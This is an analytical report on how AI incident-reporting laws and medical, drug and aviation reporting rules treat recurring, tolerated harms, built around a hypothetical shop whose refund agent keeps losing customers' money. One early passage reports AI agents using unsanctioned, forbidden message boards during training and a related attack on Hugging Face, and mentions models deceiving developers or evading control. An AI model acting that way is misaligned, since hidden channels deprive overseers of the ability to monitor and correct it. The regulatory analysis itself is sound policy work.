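A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone create or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

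California's definition doesn't depend on whether the model malfunctioned or behaved as designed. The risk has to be foreseeable, so a developer can't avoid reporting a catastrophe by saying that it foresaw the risk. A developer can publish its required transparency report as part of a system card, but it must still report incidents.

The words "single incident" exclude most recurring harm. A chatbot that contributed to one suicide a week would contribute to 52 deaths in a year, but not in a single incident. Its developer would have to report these deaths only if it had lost control of the model, which is hard to argue when the chatbot is answering much as the developer trained it to.

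The fourth kind of incident does not require anyone to be hurt, so it could cover a pattern at an early stage. But which deceptions count depends on what the "increased" risk is compared with. Every deception of this kind could count if the baseline is a model that never deceives its developer, but only the first discovery might count if the baseline is the risk that the developer has already recorded.

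The choice could matter for events like the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. If OpenAI already knew by then that its agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training, it could argue that the July board added no new risk, although the attack might count as added risk. It is also debatable whether using a forbidden channel amounts to deceiving the developer. The attack harmed a real company, but no one has suggested that it killed anyone or caused a billion dollars of damage, so California's other categories would probably not apply.

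### Shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois

New York has adopted California's definition but shortened the reporting deadline to 72 hours. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, the period starts when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore can't gain time by putting off its conclusion. Failing to report can cost 1 million dollars the first time and up to 3 million after that.

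DWT advises developers to make sure their staff can tell a technical bug from a critical safety incident. A known behaviour could go unreported at this step, because an engineer who has seen it twenty times is likely to file the next case as a bug, even if the consequences are worse.

Illinois also allows 72 hours. The definition in the senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* matches California's. The governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*.

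Each of the three laws requires very little information in a report. California's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk, lists the same four items for New York. Neither list includes the number of times the behaviour has occurred before. A developer may include that number in its description or in a later amendment, but doesn't have to.

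The federal government may also try to stop states from enforcing these laws. DWT considers the New York and California laws likely targets because President Trump has directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

### No figures yet

California has not yet published any figures on the incidents it has received. Its Office of Emergency Services must produce a first yearly report by 1 January 2027. In August 2026, the state's public list of official reports showed none filed under the entry *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

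California's yearly report on AI incidents may reveal little about recurrence. State law exempts incident reports from public-records requests and requires the yearly report to be anonymised and aggregated, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, an online legal library. If the state reported six incidents, a reader could not tell whether six developers had each had one problem or one developer had had the same problem six times.

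California also lets anyone submit a report confidentially through a portal linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. These reports could help if a developer misjudges an event, but a member of the public can rarely see a pattern spread across thousands of conversations.

### A broader definition without a duty

The OECD's definition of an AI incident fits tolerated patterns much better. As the European Commission quotes it, an incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. A series of harms can therefore count as one incident, even if the system didn't malfunction. The harms can be minor, because the OECD has a separate category for serious incidents. If an event could have caused harm but didn't, the OECD calls it an "AI hazard".

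The OECD has also developed a voluntary reporting framework so that countries can describe incidents in the same way and compare them. The Commission says it wants to align EU reporting with the framework where possible, but Article 73 still requires a report only when an incident involves one of its listed harms.

### The refund shop under each rule

The online shop would not have had to report its lost refunds under any of these laws, even in month 8:

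| Rule | Does it cover the shop? | Would the lost refunds qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | No, because ordinary customer service is not a high-risk use | Probably not, unless they also involved something like large-scale discrimination |
| Article 55 | No, though it might cover the developer of the rented model | No |
| California, New York and Illinois | No, because the shop only builds on another company's model | No |
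| OECD framework | Yes, but only voluntarily | Probably, if unpaid money counts as harm to property |

The shop's withholding falls far below the American thresholds. At 36,000 dollars a month, the shop would need more than 2,300 years to withhold a billion dollars, and even then the withholding would not be a single incident.

Whether European rules require a report depends more on what the agent is for than on how it behaves. Suppose a public authority used a similar agent to decide housing benefit claims, and people who use screen-reading software kept losing their money because they could not complete its form. The agent would be deciding on access to an essential service, and its behaviour would resemble the Commission's examples of discrimination. Once the high-risk rules apply, the agent's supplier would have to report the pattern if enough people lost their benefits. An online shop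 whose agent excluded the same people from refunds would not have to report it.

The shop's knowledge does not change these results. In month 4 the manager learns something that 900 customers would want to know, but her discovery does not trigger a report. Each customer knows only about their own refund, so they have no reason to think the agent has a general problem.

### Too many reports or too few

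A law that required a report for every recurrence would waste officials' time and might delay their response to more urgent reports. If the shop had to report each lost refund from month 4 to month 8, it would send 4,500 reports. An official who spent 20 minutes on each would need 1,500 hours to read them, and would learn the same thing every time. The Commission similarly explains that limiting reports to serious incidents keeps out information that authorities don't need to act on or know about.

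Requiring a report only when a behaviour is new would avoid a pile of reports, but the regulator wouldn't learn when the harm grew. The shop would send one report in month 1, when 300 customers lost their refunds, and none when that number tripled. Such a rule would also encourage companies to report faults early and vaguely. If the first report said that the agent "occasionally fails to complete a refund", the shop could claim that it already covered 900 losses, or 5,000.

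A rule that required reports only of new problems would be least useful when an organisation has become accustomed to a danger. Under it, NASA's engineers would have had to report the space shuttle's first eroded seal, but they might have treated similar damage on later flights as already reported. California's legislators had a better aim in SB 53, which was for public authorities to know about "ongoing and emerging risks", but the law serves that aim only when an ongoing risk causes one of its four kinds of incident.

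Grouping reports can reduce the duplication without hiding the recurrence. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI, files all news reports about one event under a single incident number. It also has a category for *variants*, which are further cases with the same system, the same causes and a similar harm. If the database recorded one of the shop's lost refunds as an incident, it could add the others as variants instead of opening 899 new entries.

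The database depends on journalists and volunteers, so its counts partly reflect how much attention a case receives. Journalists may write fifty articles about an embarrassing answer from a famous chatbot and none about hundreds of lost refunds. The shop already has the exact number of lost refunds on its dashboard. A regulator could accept one report for the whole pattern and require the shop to keep that number up to date, much as medical device makers must report when a known problem becomes more frequent.

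## How medicine and aviation report faults that recur

Nearly every useful drug has side effects that its maker knows about, so regulators had to decide long ago how to handle reports of them. US regulators ask for urgent reports of new reactions and batched reports of known ones.

### Expected side effects

eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, from an online edition of American federal regulations, sets out the main rule for approved drugs. A company must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a reaction within 15 calendar days if it is both serious and unexpected. A reaction is serious if, for example, it kills a patient or puts one in hospital. The company collects all other reactions, including serious ones that it expected, in periodic reports. These are due every quarter for three years after approval and every year after that.

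A reaction is *expected* if the drug's current labelling lists it, whether or not the company's scientists could have predicted it. A reaction that is more severe or more specific than the one listed is still unexpected. For example, if the label lists only hepatitis, the death of liver tissue is unexpected because it is more severe.

Under a rule like this, the online shop's lost refunds would have counted as unexpected even after the manager read the dashboard, because the shop had not told its customers about them. A published warning that the agent "sometimes fails to complete a refund" would not have covered a later discovery that the agent fails for people who use screen-reading software.

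Each periodic report must also list what the company has done about side effects since the previous report, so a company that leaves a known problem alone has to show the regulator each time that it has done nothing about it.

FDA's *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations* gave companies 15 working days to report that a known ("expected") serious reaction had become significantly more frequent. The agency dropped this requirement in 1997, explaining in *Postmarketing Expedited Adverse Experience Reporting for Human Drug and Licensed Biological Products* that the reports had rarely led to action and that other reports could have revealed the same problems. The reaction rates were also unreliable, since doctors don't report every reaction and companies could only estimate the number of patients from sales or production.

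This experience is a warning to anyone who wants a similar rule for AI. But the old rule counted an increase only if the rate had at least doubled since the previous reporting period, a weakness that a better rule could avoid. A reaction that became 90 percent more common each period would have been almost seven times as common after three periods without triggering a report.

### Finding a signal without counting patients

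Regulators can look for unusual reactions even if they don't know how many people take a drug. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)*, from the European Union's medicines agency, describes monitoring databases of reports with statistical summaries for each combination of drug and reaction. A standard summary is the *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR), which compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a reaction with the same share for all other drugs. Here is an invented example:

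| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | *a* = 40 | *b* = 960 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 500 | *d* = 49,500 | 50,000 |

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = 0.04 / 0.01 = 4

Liver injury's share of reports is four times as large for drug X as for other drugs. A common screening rule treats a ratio of 2 or more as worth investigating if there are at least three cases and chance is an unlikely explanation. The ratio does not mean the drug makes liver injury four times as likely. If a news story prompted another 1,000 patients to report nausea from drug X, the ratio would fall to 2, even though the same 40 people would have injured livers.

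A regulator with a shared database of complaints about AI agents could calculate the same ratio for missing refunds. The shop's agent might stand out if other agents rarely lost refunds. But the ratio would miss a fault that all agents share. If every chatbot flatters its users equally often, and users complain about it equally often, each one will have a ratio of about 1.

### Malfunctions that could hurt someone next time

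The American rule for medical devices depends more on what a fault could do if it recurred. According to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, a manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it recurred. Suppose a pump stops delivering a drug without sounding its alarm, but a nurse notices in time. The manufacturer must still report the malfunction if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure a patient.

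FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) tells companies to assume that any malfunction will happen again, so they can't avoid reporting one by arguing that it was a one-off. Once a malfunction has contributed to a death or serious injury, the manufacturer must report further cases of it, even if nobody is hurt. It can usually stop only after two years without another death or serious injury from the malfunction, or if it has good data showing that the risk has become remote.

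The device rule is much stricter than the European Union's AI Act. The Act would require the supplier of the emergency-call system to report only the misranked calls that ended in serious harm, while the device rule would probably require it to report the others as well.

The FDA also generally treats a manufacturer as aware of a problem as soon as any employee is. Under that rule, the shop could not excuse itself by saying that its support team knew about the lost refunds but its managers didn't.

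For years, however, the FDA made an exception for some familiar faults. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* reported that since 2016 manufacturers had sent reports of at least 1.1 million incidents to an internal database instead of describing each one in the public database that doctors consult. An FDA official said the programme was for well-known problems. It covered about 100 kinds of device, including surgical staplers, though companies still had to report deaths publicly.

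Fierce Biotech's *FDA shutters its alternative device report database* reports that the FDA later closed the programme and released more than 6 million reports going back to 1999. An FDA review of staplers had found over 9,000 serious injuries and 366 related deaths, and the agency proposed to put the devices in a higher risk class. A surgeon choosing a stapler needs to know how often it fails, even if the FDA already knows about the fault and summarising it can save officials a lot of reading.

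### Reporting a rise

European medical device law deals with milder known problems through *trend reporting*. Article 88 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) covers incidents that are not serious and expected side effects. A manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase in their frequency or severity if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks and make the risks unacceptable. If an adhesive patch gave a few people a rash, the manufacturer would not need to report each case, but it might need to file a report if rashes became much more common.

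The manufacturer measures the increase against the rate it gave in its own technical documentation. It also chooses the statistical method and the period of observation. According to MDCG's *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025), a draft by a group of national regulators, the manufacturer analyses a new problem, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and adds the expected rate to its documentation, after which the problem counts as expected.

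This makes sense for a rash that nobody can prevent, but it also gives the manufacturer considerable control over what counts as a rise.

### A trigger for the refund shop

Suppose one in 15 customers who lose a refund sends the shop a written complaint. In month 1, 300 customers lose their refunds, so the shop receives 20 complaints. If 20 is the usual monthly average and complaints arrive independently, the number each month follows a *Poisson distribution*, and the probability of exactly *k* complaints is 20ᵏe⁻²⁰ / *k*!.

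The probability of 32 or more complaints is 0.81 percent, and the probability of 31 or more is 1.35 percent. A rule that requires a report when the probability is below 1 percent would therefore set the threshold at 32. If nothing changed at the shop, the rule would produce a false alarm about once every ten years. However, it would be slow to detect a small rise, because if the average rose to 25, the shop would have only a 10 percent chance of reaching 32 in any month.

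The rise at the shop is much larger. The table is based on the assumption that 465 customers lose their refunds in month 2 and 675 in month 3. The last column shows the results if the shop resets its baseline each month to the previous month's number of complaints.

| Month | Lost refunds | Complaints | Threshold with a fixed baseline of 20 | Threshold with last month's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
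| 2 | 465 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| 3 | 675 | 45 | 32 | 46 |
| 4 | 900 | 60 | 32 | 62 |
| 5 | 900 | 60 | 32 | 80 |

With a fixed baseline, the shop would have to report in month 3, before its manager had noticed the problem on the dashboard. It would never have to report under the moving baseline, although complaints had tripled. The formula builds in the normalisation of deviance, because earlier increases become part of the baseline. By month 5 the shop could receive 79 complaints without having to tell anyone.

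The Global Harmonization Task Force's *Medical Devices Post Market Surveillance* (2006), guidance from regulators and industry in five parts of the world, gives a partial answer. Under this guidance, the baseline will move up after a significant increase, but the manufacturer should find the cause and bring the rate back to its old level or lower. A regulator could enforce this by keeping the original baseline on file and requiring a reason for every upward revision. Otherwise the shop could record 60 complaints a month as its new baseline.

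### Warnings before an accident

A reporting rule triggered by the rate of complaints needs a series of them, but a pilot may see a danger only once. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly escaped. That airline warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn everyone else.

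NASA has run such a system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can confidentially report a hazard or mistake. NASA's analysts remove details that would identify the person, send alerts to those who can fix the problem, and add reports to a public database. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, usually does not penalise an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

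Because the reports are voluntary, they can reveal a hazard but not how common it is. More reports about a runway might mean that it has become more dangerous or that pilots have started talking about it.

With a similar reporting system for AI, an engineer at the shop who noticed in month 2 that silent customers were not getting their money could have reported it. But she would need different protection from a pilot, who often reports her own mistake and worries about the regulator. The engineer would worry more about her job, because she would be reporting something her employer might prefer to keep.

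### What carries over to AI

The device rule's assumption that a fault will recur suits AI well, since the same model may be talking to thousands of people at once. Rates are harder to transfer. An AI company can count conversations much more accurately than a drug company can count patients, but it still has to decide which ones to include in the rate. In month 4, the shop loses 9 percent of the 10,000 refunds it owes. If its agent handles 200,000 conversations that month, the shop could describe this as a failure rate of 0.45 percent. It could halve that rate by having the agent answer another 200,000 questions about opening hours. A developer that lets people download its model and run it themselves may not know how many conversations take place.

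If each new version of a model starts with a fresh baseline, a developer that updates every few months may also never collect enough data to detect a rise. The FDA's rule on malfunctions covers "similar" devices, which generally have the same basic design, safety-related performance and intended use. AI regulators could likewise carry the baseline over between versions unless the developer showed that they were too different to compare.

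European lawmakers are considering simpler rules for medical devices, which could help or hinder the reporting of recurring faults. The European Commission proposed the rules on 16 December 2025, after an evaluation found that the existing ones caused unnecessary costs and delays (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026). Manufacturers could agree certain changes in advance with the bodies that certify devices, then make them without fresh approval. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* notes that people have long discussed plans for such changes to AI-enabled devices. A plan could also specify which failure rates the manufacturer must keep tracking after an update.

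The same proposal would make known problems less visible in other ways. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, manufacturers of higher-risk devices would update their periodic safety reports every two years instead of every year. They would also have 30 days instead of 15 to report some serious incidents, though not those involving death, serious deterioration of health or a threat to public health. For a tolerated pattern, the rarer updates matter more than the longer deadline, because a regulator may first see a known problem in a periodic report.

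AI also has no equivalent of a drug label. The FDA approves a drug's label, but a developer writes its own system card and decides how precisely to describe a model's faults. If the developer writes only that a model "may make mistakes", almost any error would count as expected. To be useful for reporting, a card would have to list particular faults, including how often each occurs and in what kind of use, and stay on file after the developer replaces it.

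## When an operator must step in

Once a regulator has learned of a pattern from an incident report, someone still has to decide whether to stop it. The online shop's lost refunds suggest that this decision doesn't depend on whether the operator designed the pattern. Suppose the losses had started with a bug in the rented model that nobody at the shop could have foreseen. In month 4 the manager would still know that 900 customers were losing their money, and she could still fix the fault for 20,000 dollars. And if the shop had deliberately designed its agent to write "Warm wishes", it would have no duty to remove the phrase, because it harms nobody.

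### What each position asks of the shop

The four positions mostly concern purpose and responsibility, so their holders do not spell out what the shop should do each month. Their views nevertheless imply roughly the following:

| Position | Month 1 | Month 4 | Month 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer's rule | Count the refunds customers receive as well as the closed tickets | Stop defending the agent by its stated aim, and change what causes the losses | Judge the fix by the new count |
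| A side effect is not a purpose | Take reasonable care to avoid harm | Continue only for a serious reason, and reduce the harm meanwhile | Deal with any harm that remains |
| Purpose lies in why the pattern stays | Nothing yet, because nobody has kept the pattern for a reason | Remove it if the savings are the reason it stays | Give back the money |
| Every behaviour traces back to design choices | Test for foreseeable harms | Correct the agent under the continuing duty of care | Keep monitoring, and compensate customers |

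Rob, a reader, argued on Astral Codex Ten that continuing a system means accepting its known results, and he illustrated this with a joke from X. Coyotes keep eating a man's outdoor cats, and each time he gets another from the shelter. His neighbour remarks that he seems to be feeding shelter cats to coyotes. The man presumably wants a pet, so Alexander could fairly deny that feeding coyotes is the man's purpose. But nobody in the debate would need to settle this question before telling him to keep the next cat indoors.

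Another reader, Leah Libresco Sargeant, draws on the doctrine of double effect and suggests asking whether a system would happily do the good without the bad if it could. Alexander finds the test interesting but doubts that it works for organisations whose members disagree. A charity's board might gladly stop paying its chief executive if the poor received just as much help, but the chief executive would object. The shop's support and finance teams might likewise disagree about the refunds. This makes it hard to say what the shop wants, but whoever has the authority to approve the fix can still be obliged to do so.

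The retention test is the least helpful guide to action. If the manager leaves the agent alone out of laziness, the lost refunds have no purpose under this test, but the customers need their money just as much. Someone who holds this view therefore needs another reason for her to act. The other three positions each provide one by month 4, without requiring proof that she wanted the savings.

### Where the duty comes from

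The shop's duty is strong in month 4 because the shop created the risk, knows about it and can remove it, and because the loss is serious enough to justify the cost. If any of these facts were different, what the shop must do might also be different.

A person who creates a risk has a stronger duty to prevent the harm than a stranger does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a woman who has put poison in a teapot and can still warn the one person who will drink from it. According to the philosopher Nathan Hanna, she must warn him even if she could use the time to save five strangers from drowning. But she may not reach him by driving over an unconscious person who is blocking the road. Similarly, the shop should repair the fault in its own agent before helping another company fix a larger one, but it may not pay for the repair by withholding other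 customers' money.

Hilbert applies a similar idea to developers who release models partly to learn from how people use them. He argues that these developers should have a strong duty of care after release and should quickly compensate anyone they harm. This seems fair, since they learn from the release while their users bear some of the risk.

To fix a problem, someone must both know about it and be able to change what causes it. A journalist who obtained the shop's figures could publish them but could not change the agent. If only the developer of the rented model could change the agent, the shop would have to tell the developer about the problem and limit the harm in the meantime.

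The more severe the harm, the less sure the operator must be before acting. If customers are losing $40 each, one bad month may justify a few days of checking. If the agent were telling people to take dangerous doses of medicine, a few credible complaints would justify switching it off while engineers investigated.

### Is leaving the agent running a way of doing harm?

The manager might reply that she did not take anyone's money and only failed to prevent a loss. Many people think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. A person who pushes a swimmer under water seems to need a much better excuse than one who fails to throw a drowning swimmer a rope.

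The philosopher Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by looking at the sequence of events that leads to the harm. Someone who *initiates* the sequence, or *sustains* it when it would otherwise have stopped, does harm. Someone who *enables* it by removing a barrier, or who *forbears to prevent* it, only allows harm. Woollard reads Foot as holding that a person brings about a result if and only if her behaviour is part of the sequence leading to it. Woollard considers the account promising but incomplete, because it does not explain what makes something part of a sequence.

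On Foot's account, the shop is hard to class as a bystander, because each month it sends the agent another 10,000 refund cases and pays for the computing the agent runs on. The man with the cats is in a similar position, because the coyotes would have nothing to eat in his garden if he stopped bringing cats home.

Not paying a refund is an omission, but Foot did not think that every omission merely allows a harm. Her example is an actor who spoils a performance by failing to turn up. The audience was relying on him to appear, just as the customers are relying on the shop to pay what it owes.

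On Warren Quinn's account, whether a manager does harm or merely allows it depends on the manager's reason for not stepping in. Suppose you are on a train heading towards someone tied to the track, and you could stop it but let it run because you want to reach your destination. Quinn thinks you kill that person, because the train is acting on your behalf. If you had some other reason and would not have minded someone else stopping the train, you would only have let the person die. A manager who leaves the agent alone for the savings would then be doing harm, while one who is merely busy and would welcome a colleague's fix would be allowing it. However, the comparison understates the busy manager's responsibility, because the manager, unlike the passenger, supplies the resources that keep the system running.

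Jonathan Bennett's account of doing and allowing harm could support the manager's choice of words. He asked, roughly, whether most of the ways a person could have behaved would have led to the harm. Most of the things the manager could have done on a given morning would have left the agent unchanged, so she would count as allowing the losses. But Bennett did not think the distinction between doing and allowing mattered morally in itself. He gave more weight to how easily the person could have avoided the harm, and the manager had an easy fix. He also wrote that "only a muddle" could make someone confuse failing to prevent a harm with having nothing to do with it.

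A developer that has published a model for anyone to download is closer to a bystander, because it cannot stop a stranger from running the model, although it did release it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woollard later argued that how the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to people who design and use machines depends partly on norms that society has yet to establish.

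### Comparing the fix with the loss

Judge Learned Hand gave American law a simple way to weigh a precaution in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man who should have been on board was away. Hand reasoned that the owner was careless if the burden of a precaution (*B*) was less than the probability of the harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*):

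*B* < *P* × *L*

From month 4, each of the 10,000 customers has a 6 percentage point higher chance of losing $40 than in month 1. The expected additional loss is 10,000 × 0.06 × $40 = $24,000 a month. A fix that returns the rate to its old level costs $20,000 once, so it is worth making even if the agent will run for only one more month. If the fix had only a 50 percent chance of working, it would save $12,000 a month on average and would be worth making if the agent would run for at least two more months.

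The relevant precaution before launch was to test what happens when customers stop replying. Suppose the test cost 2,000 dollars and there was a 10 percent chance of a fault that would cost customers 120,000 dollars over five months. If the test found the fault, the shop would make the 20,000-dollar fix, so the test would be worth 0.1 × (120,000 − 20,000) = 10,000 dollars on average, and the shop should have run it. If the chance had been only 1 percent, the test would have been worth 1,000 dollars, and the shop could reasonably have skipped it.

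The formula can mislead if the shop counts its lost savings as part of the burden. After *n* months, the burden would be 20,000 + 24,000*n* dollars and the prevented loss only 24,000*n* dollars, so the fix would never be worth making. An economist could reach the same result by treating the lost refunds as a transfer in which the shop gains exactly what customers lose. But the shop owes customers this money, and having to give up a gain it has no right to doesn't excuse it from making the fix, any more than a stolen bicycle's usefulness entitles the thief to keep it.

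Hand's comparison also applies only to future decisions. In month 9 it helps the shop decide whether to keep checking the agent, but it doesn't change what the shop owes for past losses. Between months 4 and 8, 4,500 customers lost a total of 180,000 dollars, and the shop still owes them that money after the fix.

### Legal duties after release

American product liability traditionally asks whether a product was defective when it left the manufacturer. Hilbert regards this as a gap in the law for AI systems, whose behaviour can change after release. Many American courts partly fill the gap with a *post-sale duty to warn*. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a reasonable seller would give a warning after the sale if:

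1. the seller knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk of harm;
2. the seller can identify the people at risk, who are probably unaware of it;
3. the warning can reach them and they can act on it;
4. the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The manufacturer of a twenty-year-old ladder may not know who owns it now, but a company that runs a chatbot can usually show every user a message the next time they log in, so it would struggle to use the second and third conditions as an excuse. Some states do not recognise the duty to warn, however, and the *Restatement* generally doesn't require a seller to recall a product unless a government orders it or the seller has already undertaken a recall. A seller might therefore have to warn people about a fault without having to remove it. Like the rest of product liability, this duty would probably not help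 the refund customers.

The European Union's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems. *Article 72*, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires suppliers to actively collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime. Where relevant, they must also study how it interacts with other AI systems, which could help them find patterns they would miss by testing one agent at a time. Under Article 20, a supplier that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

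Under the Act, an organisation that uses a system is a *deployer*. *Article 26* (AI Act Service Desk) requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions. If they have "reason to consider" that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the supplier and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use.

If a public authority's AI agent wrongly rejected housing benefit claims from people who use screen-reading software, a clear rise in rejections would give the authority reason to consider that the agent threatens those people's rights. The authority would then have to suspend the agent, even if nobody had designed the pattern and the supplier had not yet found the cause. Suspension could delay everyone's benefits, so the authority would need staff who could take over the claims.

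These rules have not yet taken full effect. According to the Digital Omnibus on EUR-Lex, Articles 20 and 26 start with the other postponed high-risk rules, in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. Article 72 is in another chapter, but suppliers must use the data collected under it to check compliance with requirements that start on the same dates. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

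A transitional rule in the Act could encourage suppliers to leave older systems alone, faults included. The Act generally covers a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a supplier could avoid the new duties by keeping the old design. A small repair should not count as a significant change, but a supplier might cite uncertainty about what does count as a reason to postpone a larger repair. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

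### When to leave a pattern alone

An operator can step in without removing the pattern. On Astral Codex Ten, a reader called Ajb compares Beer's rule to Chesterton's fence, the principle that people should find out why a fence is there before they take it down. A system may have useful effects besides its official purpose, and a reformer should avoid destroying them.

Suppose the shop's agent starts asking every customer for the same receipt twice. This annoys people, but 200 customers a month attach the wrong file the first time and correct it when the agent asks again. If the shop removed the second request, those customers might lose their refunds. A better fix would be for the agent to ask again only when the first file looks wrong.

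Users may also come to rely on a pattern, as OpenAI found when it withdrew GPT-4o. For example, if a chatbot starts regularly reminding people about appointments they mentioned earlier, some may stop keeping a diary. The company may still have good reasons to end the reminders, such as privacy, but it should give those users enough notice to make other arrangements.

A repair can also cause new harm. If the shop fixed the refund problem by paying every silent customer automatically, it might send money to closed accounts or reward false claims. The shop could test the repair on a random 500 of the month's 10,000 refund cases. About 45 of those customers would lose their refunds without the repair, compared with 15 if the rate returned to its month 1 level. A difference that large would probably show up within a month, and the shop could check for mistaken payments at the same time. Testing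 therefore justifies waiting a few weeks, but not five months.

### A dated record of each decision

No law described here requires an ordinary shop to record why it left a pattern in place. One solution would be for operators to keep a dated record of every known pattern that affects people significantly. Someone with authority would label each pattern *adopted* if the operator accepts it and takes responsibility for it, *limited* if it may continue only under stated conditions, or *due for removal* if the operator has set a deadline for ending it.

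The shop's entry in month 4 might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pattern | Tickets close when customers stop replying before they get their refund |
| Size | 900 customers this month; 300 in month 1 |
| Effect | Customers lose 36,000 dollars a month, and the shop keeps it |
| Label | Due for removal |
| Until then | Send reminders and offer a human contact |
| Deadline | End of month 5 |
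| Decided by | The name of the head of customer support |
| Review sooner if | The number rises, or one group of customers turns out to lose more often |

Meeting this deadline would have limited the additional lost refunds to at most 1,200, rather than 3,000. The record would also make the shop less likely to gradually accept the losses, because it would keep the month 1 figure visible and name a person who must explain any delay. If nobody chose a label for the pattern within, say, 30 days of its discovery, it would automatically become due for removal.

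A label should not change what the operator owes anyone. If calling a pattern "adopted" exempted it from incident reporting, companies would use the label to avoid reporting their worst faults. The record could also become a formality, with managers extending every deadline and giving "limited resources" as the reason. An auditor could look for this by counting how often the operator extended each deadline and checking whether the harm grew in the meantime.

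### The advantage of not looking

A record like this would help customers prove what the shop knew, which gives the shop a reason not to keep one. More generally, if an operator becomes liable only once it knows about a pattern, it can gain by not checking for patterns. The doctrine of wilful blindness does not remove this advantage, because it applies only if the operator at least suspects a pattern.

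Suppose nobody at the shop has looked at the figures by the end of month 4, and a check would cost 2,000 dollars. If the shop checks and immediately fixes the agent, it spends 22,000 dollars and gives up 96,000 dollars of savings from months 5 to 8. If it doesn't check, it spends nothing and keeps the savings. Under a rule that punishes only actual knowledge, the shop is therefore 118,000 dollars better off not checking.

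A "should have known" standard reduces this advantage but may not remove it. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that customers discover the pattern and win in court. If the court only makes the shop repay the 96,000 dollars, not checking costs the shop 24,000 dollars on average, far less than the 118,000 dollars that checking would cost. For checking to be cheaper, the court would have to award more than 118,000 / 0.25 = 472,000 dollars, nearly five times what the shop withheld. Courts may be reluctant to award that much against a company that was merely careless.

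Hilbert proposes a rebuttable presumption that a system is defective when it causes a foreseeable kind of harm. The company would then have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. An operator with no monitoring records would struggle to do so. The presumption would improve customers' chances of winning a claim, but they would first have to discover the harm.

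Duties to monitor apply earlier because failing to look is itself a violation. Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, so an inspector has records to examine. But the quality of a deployer's monitoring depends on the supplier's instructions. If the supplier tells the shop to watch the rate of closed tickets, the shop can comply fully and never learn about the refunds. Such duties should require operators to check what happens to people, for example by contacting a random sample of customers whose tickets closed in silence.

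Operators also need a reason to disclose what they find. Aviation treats pilots leniently when they report their own mistakes, and AI regulators could similarly reduce fines for an operator that reports a harmful pattern within 30 days of first seeing it and starts to correct it. The operator should still compensate customers in full. If the shop had disclosed the lost refunds in month 4, it would have avoided a fine but still repaid the 900 customers. Disclosure in month 9 would have been too late for a reduction. Without that deadline, the shop could have collected its savings for five months and still qualified by reporting the pattern just before someone else did.
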